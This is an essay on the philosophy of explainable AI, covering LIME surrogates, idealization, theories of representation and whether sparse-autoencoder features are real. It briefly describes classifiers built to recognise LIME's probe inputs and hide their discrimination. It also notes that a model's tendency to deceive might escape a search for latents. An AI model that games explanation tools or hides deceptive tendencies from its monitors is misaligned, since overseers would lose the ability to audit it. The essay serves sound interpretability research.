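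To reject P3, Fleisher adapts an account of understanding from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. On this account, someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation containing information about the relevant causal patterns and can use that information. A causal pattern is a regularity in how one variable changes when someone intervenes on another. It may hold only within limits and may have exceptions.

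LIME satisfies the causal part of this account better than the term "rationalization" suggests. It changes the inputs and records the classifier's outputs, so its data come from interventions. But it intervenes only on the inputs, so it gives no direct information about the activations between input and output.

Fleisher then argues that false models can convey causal patterns. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. No such gas exists. The van der Waals equation is more accurate over a wider range:

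$$\left(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT.$$

Here $a$ reflects the attraction between molecules and $b$ the space they take up. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. Students who learn this simpler law still come to understand something about gases, and physicists know when it is close enough. The law works by a different mechanism from a real gas and is not perfectly accurate, so it has the two properties that are disqualifying under P3.

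Many false models are simply wrong rather than idealized. Fleisher suggests three signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization, and he finds all three in LIME.

A falsehood can make a model simple enough to understand. A person could work through one of LIME's linear models with pen and paper. Fleisher concedes that a mistake can also make a model simpler, so simplicity counts in the falsehood's favor only when the model also succeeds in other ways, such as in its predictions.

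Another is what he calls *flagging*, which means setting something in a model to an obviously false value to show that it makes no difference. The gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero. LIME greys out everything in the photograph except the cat's face.

A model can also leave out things that do make a difference, so that its users can concentrate on one pattern. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not, which is puzzling if natural selection favours the selfish. Gerald Wilkinson explained it in 1984 by treating the exchange as a game that two bats play repeatedly, in which sharing benefits each bat in the long run. Models of this kind assume an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction matter so much to real bats that including them would obscure the effect of reciprocity, so the model leaves them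 out. Similarly, LIME ignores large changes to the input. An applicant who wants to know what to do next may care more about the effect of a small rise in income than about the effect of a tenfold increase in debt.

These last two signs conflict when LIME gives a feature a weight of zero. The feature may make no difference, or LIME may have suppressed the difference it makes, and someone looking at the greyed-out patch cannot tell from the picture which is true. A physicist who uses the ideal gas law, by contrast, knows that molecules attract each other and roughly when that attraction becomes important.

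The argument also has a logical gap, because P3 is the claim that explanations of this kind *probably* do not provide much understanding, and a few successful models from physics and biology do not refute that. Fleisher argues that idealizing can make understanding more likely. But he also admits that successful uses may be rare at present, and that LIME's account of which features mattered often differs from that of SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide credit among features. If successful uses are rare, P3 could be true of current methods. His argument is more convincing against the claim that surrogates can *never* give real understanding, which is the claim his conclusion rejects.

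### A model of a model

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez thinks the usual theories of idealization don't apply to surrogates, because a surrogate is a model of another model, whereas the gas law is a model of something in the world. He agrees with Fleisher that surrogates can give understanding, but for different reasons.

He focuses on surrogates of a whole system that are simple enough for non-experts, such as short rule lists and small decision trees. He compares them with the *toy models* of science, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board ends up segregated. A toy model usually has the same target as a detailed scientific model, some phenomenon in the world, whereas a toy surrogate's target is the detailed model itself.

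Philosophers often distinguish two kinds of idealization, and Páez argues that toy surrogates are neither. A *Galilean* idealization leaves out detail to make a problem tractable, until better mathematics or computers allow scientists to restore it. Nobody intends to restore the detail missing from a toy surrogate, and doing so would turn it into the network it was supposed to explain. An *Aristotelian* idealization removes everything except the factors that make a difference. Páez objects that many different surrogates can be equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), while there should be only one correct set of difference-makers. He concludes that surrogates have "no known ground truth".

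This conclusion is too strong. Páez supports it with a remark by Benjamin Letham and colleagues about rule lists for predicting strokes, but they fitted those lists to medical data, not to the outputs of another model. Many rule lists may predict strokes equally well, but whether changing a given input changes a particular network's output is a matter of fact. Suppose two surrogates agree with the network on all the available data, one using income and the other using postcode. Changing each input while holding the other fixed can show which surrogate is right. The Rashomon effect is a reason to doubt any surrogate chosen for its fidelity alone, but surrogates can still be tested against the network.

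Páez proposes that we judge surrogates as tools. A toy surrogate has to approximate the network reasonably well, and user tests have to show that people can understand it. He describes a study in which Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted a decision tree from a random forest that predicted diabetes. People who had the tree answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people who had a rule list. On this view, understanding is a measurable ability to use the system and to say what it would do in other circumstances.

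A patient might also decide from the diabetes tree to lower her cholesterol and smoke less, which Páez presents as one of the tree's main benefits. The tree shows which changes would alter her classification, but whether they would alter her risk of diabetes depends on what causes the disease. Páez accepts that a surrogate alone does not show this.

### Telling idealization from deception

Emily Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024) sets out how one might test whether a surrogate's distortions are acceptable. It begins with an unacceptable one. In 2021 the Dutch health institute used a model of nitrogen pollution that saved computing time by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and its makers later dropped the assumption. The gas law also contains falsehoods,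 so falsehood alone cannot explain what went wrong with the nitrogen model.

Her framework covers what an explanation is for, what kind of idealization it involves and why that kind suits the purpose, what rule the idealization has to satisfy, and whether the people who receive the explanation understand its limits. The purpose matters because one might want to know either how the surrogate relates to the network (a *model-model* question) or how the network, or an explanation of it, relates to things outside (a *model-world* question). The patient who wants to avoid diabetes needs an answer to a model-world question, but the tree was built to answer a model-model one.

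Sullivan provisionally assumes that LIME and similar methods aim at *minimalist* idealization, as the philosopher Michael Strevens describes it, which may distort only what makes no difference. She proposes three possible rules. For a network $f$ and surrogate $s$, they are roughly as follows:

- *Map*: $s(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$.
- *Elimination*: removing any of the features that $s$ treats as irrelevant leaves $f$'s decision unchanged.
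- *Prob*: the probability that a chosen rule holds for an input is greater than some threshold $t$.

In the two-bit network, whose output is $a$, a surrogate can pass one of these rules and badly fail another. The surrogate "output $b$" fails the map rule, but it agrees with the network on 90% of inputs, so it passes the probabilistic version with a threshold of 0.8. It also treats $a$ as irrelevant, but setting $a$ to 0 changes the output in every state where $a$ was 1, which is half of them, so the surrogate fails elimination badly. In the other half, $a$ is already 0 and the test detects nothing. The result of an elimination test therefore depends on what replaces the removed feature, and the same problem arises with grey patches in a photograph.

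Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP are at serious risk of failing these standards. She cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. She also argues that Fleisher shows only that such methods are meant to idealize, not that they succeed.

Sullivan suggests that several imperfect models might explain a network better together than any one does alone. Chemists use two theories of bonding with incompatible assumptions because each is useful for different things. LIME, SHAP and other methods could complement one another in the same way, and a trick that makes one give a misleading explanation may not work on the rest. But researchers would need a rule for weighing the methods when they conflict, and Sullivan does not claim to have one.

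### Who checks the distortion, and against what?

Fleisher considers the worry that nobody can be sure a surrogate's account of a network is true when nobody understands the network. He replies that science is in the same position. We have access to subatomic particles and the evolution of bats only through models, and we trust those models because they predict well and have other virtues. He argues that surrogates should meet the same standards.

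The comparison is weakest here because researchers usually have no theory that predicts where a linear approximation of a network will break down, even though they have every weight. Physicists can derive a series of corrections to the gas law from a more fundamental theory and show that the corrections are too small to matter at low pressure and high temperature. They therefore also know why the law stops working under other conditions.

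However, researchers can run a network as often as they like, which no one can do with the evolution of bats. This makes it easy to compare a surrogate model's outputs with the network's, but the result depends heavily on which inputs they choose. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated on real cases but recognized the artificial inputs that LIME generates and gave innocuous answers to those. LIME's linear model fitted the artificial cases well but hid the feature on which the real decisions depended, so LIME needs to be checked on inputs it did not generate.

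The people who most need to check an explanation's limits may be unable to. A physicist can look up the limits of the gas law, but a person refused a loan by a bank sees a bar chart, cannot query the classifier, and has to trust a company that may prefer one explanation to another. Sullivan warns of "explanation hacking", in which someone picks the explanation that users will find agreeable. Even an accurate surrogate can mislead users who take it for a description of the network's reasoning.

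### How a model can be about something it does not resemble

The argument so far assumes that a linear equation can represent a network. Philosophers of science disagree about what makes a model represent one thing rather than another, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about what a surrogate model represents.

On *similarity* accounts, such as those of Ronald Giere and Michael Weisberg, a model represents its target by resembling it closely enough in relevant respects. A linear model has almost nothing in common with a network of many layers, except that its outputs are close to the network's for some inputs. If that is the relevant respect, the linear model can represent the network. But similarity alone cannot make one thing a model of another, because similarity is symmetric. Two networks trained on the same data may resemble each other far more than either resembles a decision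 tree, yet neither is a model of the other.

Alternatively, a model may represent something by allowing people to draw conclusions about it. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, takes an example from the philosopher James Nguyen, who compares an ordinary photograph of Barack Obama with a copy in which the colours are inverted. The inverted copy looks less like him, but someone who knows about the inversion can learn just as much from it. Sullivan uses this example to defend networks as models of the world, and the same reasoning applies to surrogates as models of networks, provided people have the right rule for interpreting them.

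Mauricio Suárez's *inferential* account is built on this idea but says as little as possible about how it works. A model has to point towards its target and allow "competent and informed agents" to draw specific inferences about that target. A LIME model does both, at least for a developer who knows how LIME works. Whether it does so for the applicant depends on what the bank tells her. Páez quotes Tarja Knuuttila's objection that such a minimal account does not explain how people learn from models. The account also gives little help in finding out why a particular inference went wrong.

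### The DEKI account, applied to LIME

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen break representation into four parts: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation, or DEKI. One of their examples is the Phillips machine, built in 1949, in which water flowing between tanks stands for money moving around an economy. The machine *denotes* the economy, and its tanks and pipes denote parts of it. The machine *exemplifies* a property if it has that property and draws attention to it, so it exemplifies its rate of flow but not its wetness. A *key* converts the exemplified properties into ones that an economy could have, for example by converting a number of litres into a number of pounds. The user then *imputes* the converted properties to the economy. If the resulting claim is false, the machine still represents the economy, but inaccurately.

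To apply this to LIME, take a classifier that scores loan applications from income $i$ and debt $d$, in suitable units, by the formula

$$f(i, d) = 4i - i^2 - 3d.$$

The bank lends at a score of 1 or more. An applicant with $i = 1$ and $d = 1$ scores 0, so the bank refuses her. Write $u$ for a change in her income and $v$ for a change in her debt. Her score then becomes

$$f = 2u - u^2 - 3v.$$

LIME does not know this formula. Suppose it queries the classifier about her actual application and four variants, with income and debt each half a unit higher or lower, and gives each variant a quarter of the weight of the original. With no complexity penalty, the best linear fit is

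$$g = -0.125 + 2u - 3v.$$

This differs from the classifier's score by 0.125 at all five points. The linear model $g$ denotes the classifier's behaviour near this applicant because the person who ran LIME set it up to do so. It exemplifies its two weights, 2 and −3. LIME would have returned a linear model for any classifier, so $g$ does not exemplify its linearity, just as the Phillips machine does not exemplify its wetness.

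A suitable key converts a weight $w$ on a feature into a local sensitivity, meaning that if the feature changes by a small amount $\delta$ and nothing else changes, the score changes by about $w\delta$. The user can then claim that, for this applicant, half a unit less debt would raise the classifier's score by about 1.5, and half a unit more income would raise it by about 1. The true figures are 1.5 and 0.75. For changes of up to half a unit, the error in such a claim is at most 0.25.

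Other people might read the same weight with a different key.

| Reading of the weight 2 on income | What the claim is about | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Near this applicant, a unit of income is worth about 2 points | Local sensitivity | Yes, to within 0.25 for changes of up to half a unit |
| More income always raises the score | The classifier as a whole | No, the score falls once $i$ exceeds 2 |
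| The classifier multiplies income by 2 | Its internal operations | No, it computes $4i - i^2$ |
| People with more income are better at repaying | The world | The classifier cannot settle this |

Rudin's objection and the charge of rationalization are strongest when people interpret a weight as an internal operation. They are much weaker against a claim about local sensitivity, which may be accurate even though $g$ and $f$ work differently. The user still needs to know the margin of error. For example, $g$ predicts that 0.5625 more units of income would raise the applicant's score to 1, but the classifier would score her at about 0.81 and refuse her again.

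The key can also be used to cheat. In the two-bit network, we could defend the surrogate "output $b$" by adopting a key on which $b$ stands for $a$. The imputed claim would then be true, but only because whoever wrote the key already knew the answer. The same problem arises when the mapping requirement permits too many conversions between a model and its target. A key is informative only if people fix it before they know which reading would make the model correct, and then test the claims it produces.

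### Explanatory fictions

Alisa Bokulich goes further and argues that a model can explain even when it refers to things that do not exist. Her main examples come from the border between classical and quantum physics. For example, physicists use the closed paths that an electron would follow if it obeyed classical mechanics to explain certain regularities in the spectra of atoms in strong magnetic fields, even though, according to quantum mechanics, electrons do not follow such paths.

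Bokulich thinks a useful fiction explains only if it meets two conditions. It has to reproduce the pattern of dependence in the real system, so that scientists can use it to work out correctly what would have happened if things had been different. Scientists must also show, in a *justificatory step*, that the case falls within the range where the fiction can be trusted. Classical orbits meet both conditions, partly because quantum theory itself shows how they are related to the spectrum. Bokulich contrasts them with Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers once used to predict the positions of the planets. Scientists do not regard epicycles as an explanation of the planets' motion.

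For neural networks, this standard is stricter than matching outputs and looser than matching parts. A surrogate's internal variables may be fictional as long as it gives correct answers to a stated range of what-if questions and someone has shown why it can be trusted for those questions. For LIME, the justification might be an error bound like the one that holds for the loan classifier. Researchers seldom have such a bound for a real network.

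A latent could also be a fiction of this sort. The "both" latent in the two-bit network matches no step of the computation. Removing its contribution from the state (1, 1) leaves (0, 0) and changes the output from 1 to 0, which an explanation that mentions the latent would predict correctly. But it would be wrong to say that the network outputs 1 *because* both bits are 1, since that implies that changing $b$ alone would change the output, and it does not. The latent supports correct answers about removing a direction but wrong answers about the bits. Under Bokulich's test, we would therefore have to specify which questions a latent is supposed to answer before deciding whether it explains.

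### Theories that only have to fit the observations

A more radical way to defend surrogates is to deny that they describe a network's internal workings at all. *Constructive empiricism*, which Bas van Fraassen set out in 1980, holds that science aims at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it, but doesn't require believing in the unobservable things it describes.

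Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, turn this into a procedure for surrogates. They propose that a readable surrogate should accompany a network for as long as the network is in use, along with a record of observations and of every decision made in building the surrogate. The surrogate must agree with the network on every observation collected so far, and its maintainers must revise it if a new observation contradicts it. They demonstrate the idea with an algorithm that maintains a set of rules for a neural network trained to classify tabular data. Their scheme includes no claim that the network follows these rules.

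This is stricter than ordinary practice, in which people accept a surrogate that agrees with the network most of the time. It is also more lenient, because it guarantees nothing about untried inputs. Van Fraassen's standard covers everything observable, including what nobody ever observes, so believing that a theory meets it always involves some risk. Müller and colleagues replace it with a condition an auditor can check.

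The two-bit network shows what their condition can achieve. The surrogate "output $b$" matches the network until the first input on which the bits differ. The chance that it matches on $n$ random inputs in a row is $0.9^n$, or about 12% for 20 inputs and 0.5% for 50, so regular checking will soon expose the mistake. But checking can't expose it if the bits always agree in the data, and the surrogate then meets the condition as well as the correct one does. A table listing every past input with its output would also pass. To rule out such a table, Müller and colleagues need their further requirements that the surrogate have a readable structure and serve its users' purposes.

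Constructive empiricism also fits networks less well than physics. Van Fraassen is agnostic about electrons because nobody can see them, but anyone with the right access can record all of a network's activations, even if they are hard to understand. Müller and colleagues allow a surrogate's users to count additional measurements from the black box as observations. If the users include activations, the surrogate must agree with those too, and it begins to look like an explanation of the internal process. How much an empiricist surrogate must reveal about the inside of a network therefore depends on what its users count as observations.

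### Representing a network and supporting an explanation

Many of the difficulties so far come from treating the construct itself as the explanation, which it need not be. Sullivan describes several philosophers who separate an idealization's value from what it represents. Insa Lawler argues that idealizations help scientists extract truths without being part of what the scientists come to understand. Natalia Carrillo and Tarja Knuuttila regard idealized models as artefacts that people build for particular purposes.

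The example of the wolves and huskies fits this description well. LIME's picture suggests that the classifier relies on snow. A researcher could test this by pasting huskies onto snowy backgrounds and wolves onto grass. If the labels follow the background, the classifier's reliance on snow explains its mistakes. The researcher might not have found this explanation without the linear model, but the linear model is not part of it. The experiment provides the evidence, so it no longer matters whether the linear model resembled the classifier.

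Probes, dictionaries and surrogates can all be on either side of this distinction.

| Construct | It represents the network if someone claims that | It supports an explanation if someone uses it to |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | its direction is the variable the network uses for a property | measure whether information about the property is present |
| Dictionary | its latents are features that the network computes with | sort activations and choose what to test next |
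| Surrogate | its dependencies hold in the network, under a stated key | find inputs on which the network may behave unexpectedly |

The claims in the middle column require the construct to correspond to the network in the stated way. The uses in the right-hand column have weaker requirements. A probe used as an instrument must respond to the right property, not to something correlated with it. A construct used as evidence for a claim must give results that are more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. An exploratory aid has the weakest requirement, because a misleading suggestion wastes only the time it takes to test, provided that someone does test it. A company that shows customers a LIME chart without testing what it suggests is not using the chart as an exploratory aid.

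In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes to avoid the dispute by replacing the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". He holds that a scientific explanation has to be true. Surrogates are false, so they do not explain, but they can be "true enough" to help people understand. Understanding a system then means using it successfully, and different users may need different tools for that.

Part of Páez's case for giving up on explanation is weak. He argues that nobody can give a true description of a deep network's computation because nobody can verify the weights in its hidden layers, and he notes that many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. That is an obstacle for someone trying to work out the weights from the outputs alone, but a developer can read them directly. Páez also denies that networks contain mechanisms, because their operations are mathematical, but Rabiza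 answers that objection.

The proposal to focus on understanding does not depend on those arguments, and it has the great merit of being testable. The results are mixed. Páez reports an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues in which people received advice from an automated system. Rule-based explanations helped them identify the factor behind a piece of advice, but did not help them predict the system's advice in new situations. By Páez's standard, these people gained only part of what understanding requires.

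Páez's proposal removes the demand that a surrogate share the network's parts and operations, but the surrogate still has to get the network's behaviour approximately right for the questions its users will ask. If understanding a network means being able to say correctly what it would do in other circumstances, a surrogate that makes people confident and wrong has not given them understanding, however simple and useful they find it.

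## Whether dictionary features exist in the network or only in the description

Whether a latent exists in the network or is only a useful description depends partly on what people mean by "feature". Interpretability researchers use the word both for something inside a network and for something the network responds to.

### Vehicles and contents

Philosophers of mind call these the *vehicle* and the *content* of a representation. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the roads are their content. In an image classifier, a vehicle might be a neuron or a direction, and its content might be curves or dog heads. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers in the field often confuse the two. Williams collected examples in an earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In one influential paper, Chris Olah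 and colleagues write that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles, but also describe neurons that recognize "dog related features, including heads", which are contents.

The confusion can make realism about features look stronger than it is. Suppose someone claims that a language model has a Golden Gate Bridge feature. The bridge exists, and so does the direction, since an activation space contains every direction. The claim needs evidence that this direction's function is to carry information about the bridge to later steps. If the model treats texts about the bridge differently from other texts, that is evidence about content, but it does not show that there is a single vehicle, because the model might recognize the bridge in several unrelated ways.

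The same confusion can make realism look weaker. If the latent also responds to ferries in San Francisco Bay, its label is wrong, but the direction may still be a real part of the network that represents something different from what the label says. If the direction has no effect, the network may still represent the bridge elsewhere.

A feature, if it is something in the network, is a vehicle, meaning something that carries content, and naming it adds a claim about what that content is. Philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle gets its content from the inputs that activate it, its effects on outputs, its training history or its relations to other vehicles. Williams and colleagues point out that these theories suggest different experiments, and Harding has turned some of the theories into criteria for probes.

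### The strong feature hypothesis

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which nobody can disentangle into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. This assumes that a network has such units. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, named the assumption the *strong feature hypothesis* and argued against it in 2024. It helps to separate three claims:

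- *Weak*: for some properties, there is a direction $w$ such that $w \cdot h$ tracks the property and the network uses it.
- *Atomic*: every variable in the network's computation is the extent of an activation along some direction.
- *Strong*: the atomic claim is true, and each of these directions has one meaning that a person can understand on its own.

Only the strong claim implies that a large enough catalogue of labelled latents would describe the whole computation. Unlike the atomic claim, it concerns what representations mean (their contents) as well as what carries them (their vehicles). A network comparing two numbers might store a running total along one direction, as the atomic claim requires, even though the total means little to anyone who doesn't know the procedure.

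Smith accepts the weak claim, at least in the sense that researchers can often find properties encoded as directions. He finds the atomic claim more defensible than the strong one but doubts it too. Even thousands of examples supporting the weak claim would not establish the atomic one, especially if they came from a method that can find only directions.

A counterexample to the atomic claim would be a variable that needs more than one direction. A network could store the day of the week, numbered $k = 0$ to $6$, as a point on a circle:

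$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

If a network places the days of the week on a circle, moving three days ahead is a rotation, which mixes the two coordinates. The first coordinate alone cannot distinguish day 1 from day 6, so the network needs a plane to represent the day, even though the day is a single variable. Smith cites work that he thinks shows the one-dimensional model is incomplete. A defender could broaden "feature" to include planes, but each such change makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

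### Smith's arguments

One of Smith's arguments is that explaining understanding by features leads to a regress. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must then understand the feature, and adding another feature raises the same problem. At some point the network must simply do something with a number, and if that is enough for understanding, the feature was not what produced it. Smith now thinks this argument always refuted versions of the hypothesis that give each feature a single readable meaning. That seems too strong, because a realist can agree that a direction gets its content from its use and still hold that each direction has one simple, stable use. The regress shows that a feature alone does not explain understanding, but only experiments can show how simple its uses are.

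Smith takes another argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of *tacit* representation, in which a system reliably follows a rule that no part of it states. The two-bit network, whose output is $a$, always ignores $b$, but neither coordinate holds the instruction "ignore $b$". The output step just does not read $b$. A perfect dictionary of the network's states would contain no latent for the rule, although the rule is true of the network and predicts its behaviour. Similarly, a language model's tendency to deceive might consist of many small habits, none of which stands for deception. A search that found no deception latent would therefore not show that the model was honest. Researchers have found a direction connected with refusing requests, but Smith warns against assuming that every state of interest has one. It is unknown how much of language models' behaviour is tacit in this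 way.

Smith also argues that researchers should use function to understand representations, not the other way round, because a representation gets its meaning from its function. People usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. But two latents could be active on the same French texts while one helps to choose the language of the next word and the other does nothing. To tell them apart, we have to know what later steps do with them.

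In a late 2025 review of his own essay, Smith wrote that "SAE realism" had become much less influential. He thought people still found SAEs useful for debugging, but as approximate tools for exploration rather than a way to find a model's true variables. He left open whether they were worth the effort, and wished he had said outright that the strong hypothesis was wrong. This is one participant's impression of his field. Opinion may also have shifted because SAEs disappointed people in practice, which is a separate question from whether features exist.

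### More than one correct division

Larger dictionaries often split a latent into several more specific ones. Researchers tend to see this as a problem because they assume that a network has one correct set of parts, an assumption that Williams and colleagues call the "One True Decomposition" and reject. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which of them is the real mechanism, and an activity treated as simple at one level has its own mechanism at the next. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

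This removes one objection to latents, since a latent for dogs and several latents for breeds could all be correct. But it does not make every decomposition correct. The "both" latent in the two-bit network, for example, is not a finer or coarser description of any step in the computation.

### Real patterns

Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* takes a position between realism and fiction on whether people really have beliefs. Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* summarizes the range of answers and applies them to AI. Jerry Fodor thought beliefs correspond directly to physical items in the brain. Paul Churchland thought there are no beliefs and neuroscience will replace the concept. Dennett thought beliefs need not match individual parts of the brain, but predict behaviour well enough to count as real.

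Dennett illustrates his test for a real pattern with six images made of black and white dots. An image contains a real pattern if someone could rebuild it, perhaps with a few errors, from a message shorter than a list of every dot. The pattern is real whether or not anyone has noticed it. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) applies this test to machine learning and treats training as a search for real patterns in the training data. An SAE looks for patterns in a network's activations instead.

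Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked out a version of this test for SAEs. The sender transmits the coefficients, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation. If $L_0$ latents out of $D$ are active and each coefficient takes $B$ bits, the message for one token (a word or piece of a word) takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)\ \text{bits}.$$

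An SAE trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had 65 active latents out of 25,000. With $B = 7$, sending these latents takes 1,405 bits, compared with 5,376 for sending the values of all 768 neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because its reconstruction captured only 93% of the variance.

The receiver also needs the dictionary, which takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per entry. The shorter messages save that many bits after roughly 39,000 tokens. Counting the dictionary's length helps rule out a dictionary that memorizes, with one latent for every possible state. Ayonrinde and colleagues reject such a dictionary because each message would take 13,993 bits, but they got that figure by multiplying the two terms in the bracket. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006 bits. The better reason to reject it is that it has to contain every activation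 in full, so using it never saves as many bits as it takes to send.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also show when compression favours a latent like "both". In the two-bit network each latent is either off or on at a fixed strength, so the sender only has to say which. For a latent that is on with probability $p$, this takes on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\ \text{bits}.$$

| How often the bits agree | Latents for $a$ and $b$ | Latents for "both", "only $a$" and "only $b$" |
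|---|---|---|
| 90% of inputs | 2.00 bits | 1.57 bits |
| 50% (independent) | 2.00 bits | 2.43 bits |

This improves on the L1 penalty, which favours "both" even when the bits are independent. But compression also favours "both" once the bits agree on more than about 77% of inputs, even though the network has not changed. A description of the activations can therefore be short because of patterns in the inputs. Ayonrinde and colleagues, for example, trained SAEs directly on images of handwritten digits, so the features they found are patterns in handwriting and not in a network. The shortest descriptions used pen strokes, while other settings gave small dots or whole digits.

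Compression therefore has to be combined with prediction. For a latent to count as a real pattern in a network's computation, it should pass three tests:

- It shortens the description of the activations at a fixed level of error, counting the length of the dictionary.
- It still does so on inputs that nobody used to train the dictionary.
- It improves predictions of what the network will do, including after someone changes an activation, compared with an equally long description that omits it.

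When the bits $a$ and $b$ usually agree, the "both" latent passes the first two tests but not the third. With latents for $a$ and $b$, the rule for the output is "copy $a$". With latents for "both", "only $a$" and "only $b$", the rule is "output 1 if 'both' or 'only $a$' is active", which is longer and no more accurate.

On this view, a latent can be real without being one of a network's basic units, and different dictionaries can capture different real patterns. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) take this view of grammar in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, arguing that linguistic constructs such as case marking are real patterns that help explain both brains and language models, even if a model's internal representations do not exactly match any particular theory of syntax.

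*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that if a network's components have no simpler interpretation, an attempt to compress them will fail, and the failure will indicate that no such interpretation exists. In practice, the attempt could also fail because the researchers searched badly.

### Real vehicles, convenient contents

The philosopher Frances Egan is a realist about vehicles, the internal states that carry content, but not about the contents themselves. Mace and Roskies write in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* takes a pragmatic view of content and denies that there is a substantive relation of representation. Applied to a network, this view would mean that a direction can be a real cause of the output while the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is a gloss that researchers choose because it helps them explain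 what the network does.

A fictionalist treats talk of representation as a useful pretence, a position Mark Sprevak has examined for neuroscience. It differs from Bokulich's view of explanatory fictions, such as classical electron orbits, because in fictionalism about representation the parts may be real and only their meaning fictional.

Neither position makes it easier to show that a latent is a part of the network. Egan's realism about vehicles requires a real vehicle, and the "both" latent is not one, whatever we label it. Her view also leaves it unclear what makes a direction a vehicle. Two neighbouring directions will usually both affect the output, and if content is only a gloss, we cannot identify the vehicle as the one that really carries the content. Mace and Roskies call the two halves of her view, realism about vehicles and content as a gloss, "uneasy bedfellows".

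*Use and usability* (2026) suggests that the dispute about whether representations "really exist" loses its force because scientists use many notions of representation, each with its own role. This helps if people say which notion they mean. Unused information counts as a representation under some notions and not under others, but whether the network uses it is still a matter of fact.

### If you can manipulate it, it is real

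*Entity realists* believe in many of the things that scientific theories describe without having to believe the theories. Ian Hacking defended this view by pointing out that physicists spray electrons at other things to study those things. *Entity Realism About Mental Representations* (Nanay, 2019) tries to shift the debate about mental representations toward entity realism and away from whether the theory that posits them is true. *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson, 2025) disputes such attempts to base realism about representations on observation and manipulation.

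Goedecke advises against trusting any pattern in a model until someone has boosted or reduced it and seen the behaviour change. Latents are easy to manipulate, so entity realism looks promising for them, but if being able to change the output were sufficient for being real, almost every direction in the two-bit network would be real. Removing the "both" latent can change the output, and so can a large enough change along any direction except the $b$ axis.

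Hacking's electrons meet a higher standard, because physicists use their known properties to produce specific effects in other things. A latent would meet the corresponding standard if it produced an effect that someone had predicted and that neighbouring directions do not produce. Even then, the result would support realism only about a vehicle. To say that the vehicle represents a bridge, we also need an account of content, and Drayson's point about theory is strongest here.

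### Features as a basis for understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, make a stronger case for realism. They argue that language models have forms of understanding that consist in seeing connections. The most basic is conceptual understanding, in which a model forms a feature that unites the many ways something can appear. Factual understanding connects features with one another, and principled understanding replaces memorized facts with a rule that generates them. This account would have no basis if features were only convenient descriptions.

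Their main example is a latent that Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages (*sensitivity*). It reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, though it might respond weakly to similar bridges (*specificity*). When the team artificially raised the latent's value, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's (*causal efficacy*).

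Together, these tests are considerably better evidence than inspecting the texts that activate a latent. Sensitivity and specificity support a claim about the latent's content, and causal efficacy supports a claim about the vehicle, the internal state that carries that content. The causal evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because steering of this kind usually raises a latent far above its normal range. Steering therefore shows what the direction can do, which may differ from what it does on ordinary inputs.

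Beckmann and Queloz also give a general reason to expect features. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, so the model learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions, and never learns distinctions that don't improve them. This argument makes it plausible that models contain useful distinctions, but it doesn't make it plausible that each has its own direction or that an SAE will find it. Beckmann and Queloz admit in a footnote that researchers still debate whether SAEs find genuine features. They also accept that some features will not match any human concept, so they do not hold the strong feature hypothesis.

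They also partly escape Smith's regress, because they connect understanding to how a model uses a feature to produce outputs. But then a list of latents describes only part of the understanding, and the rest is in the operations that use those latents.

### Are latents the building blocks of meaning?

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether latents undermine *holism*, the view that a word's meaning comes from its relations to other words. Language models seem to support holism because they represent words as points in a space where similar words lie close together. Latents suggest instead that the meaning of "king" is a sum of simpler meanings such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*.

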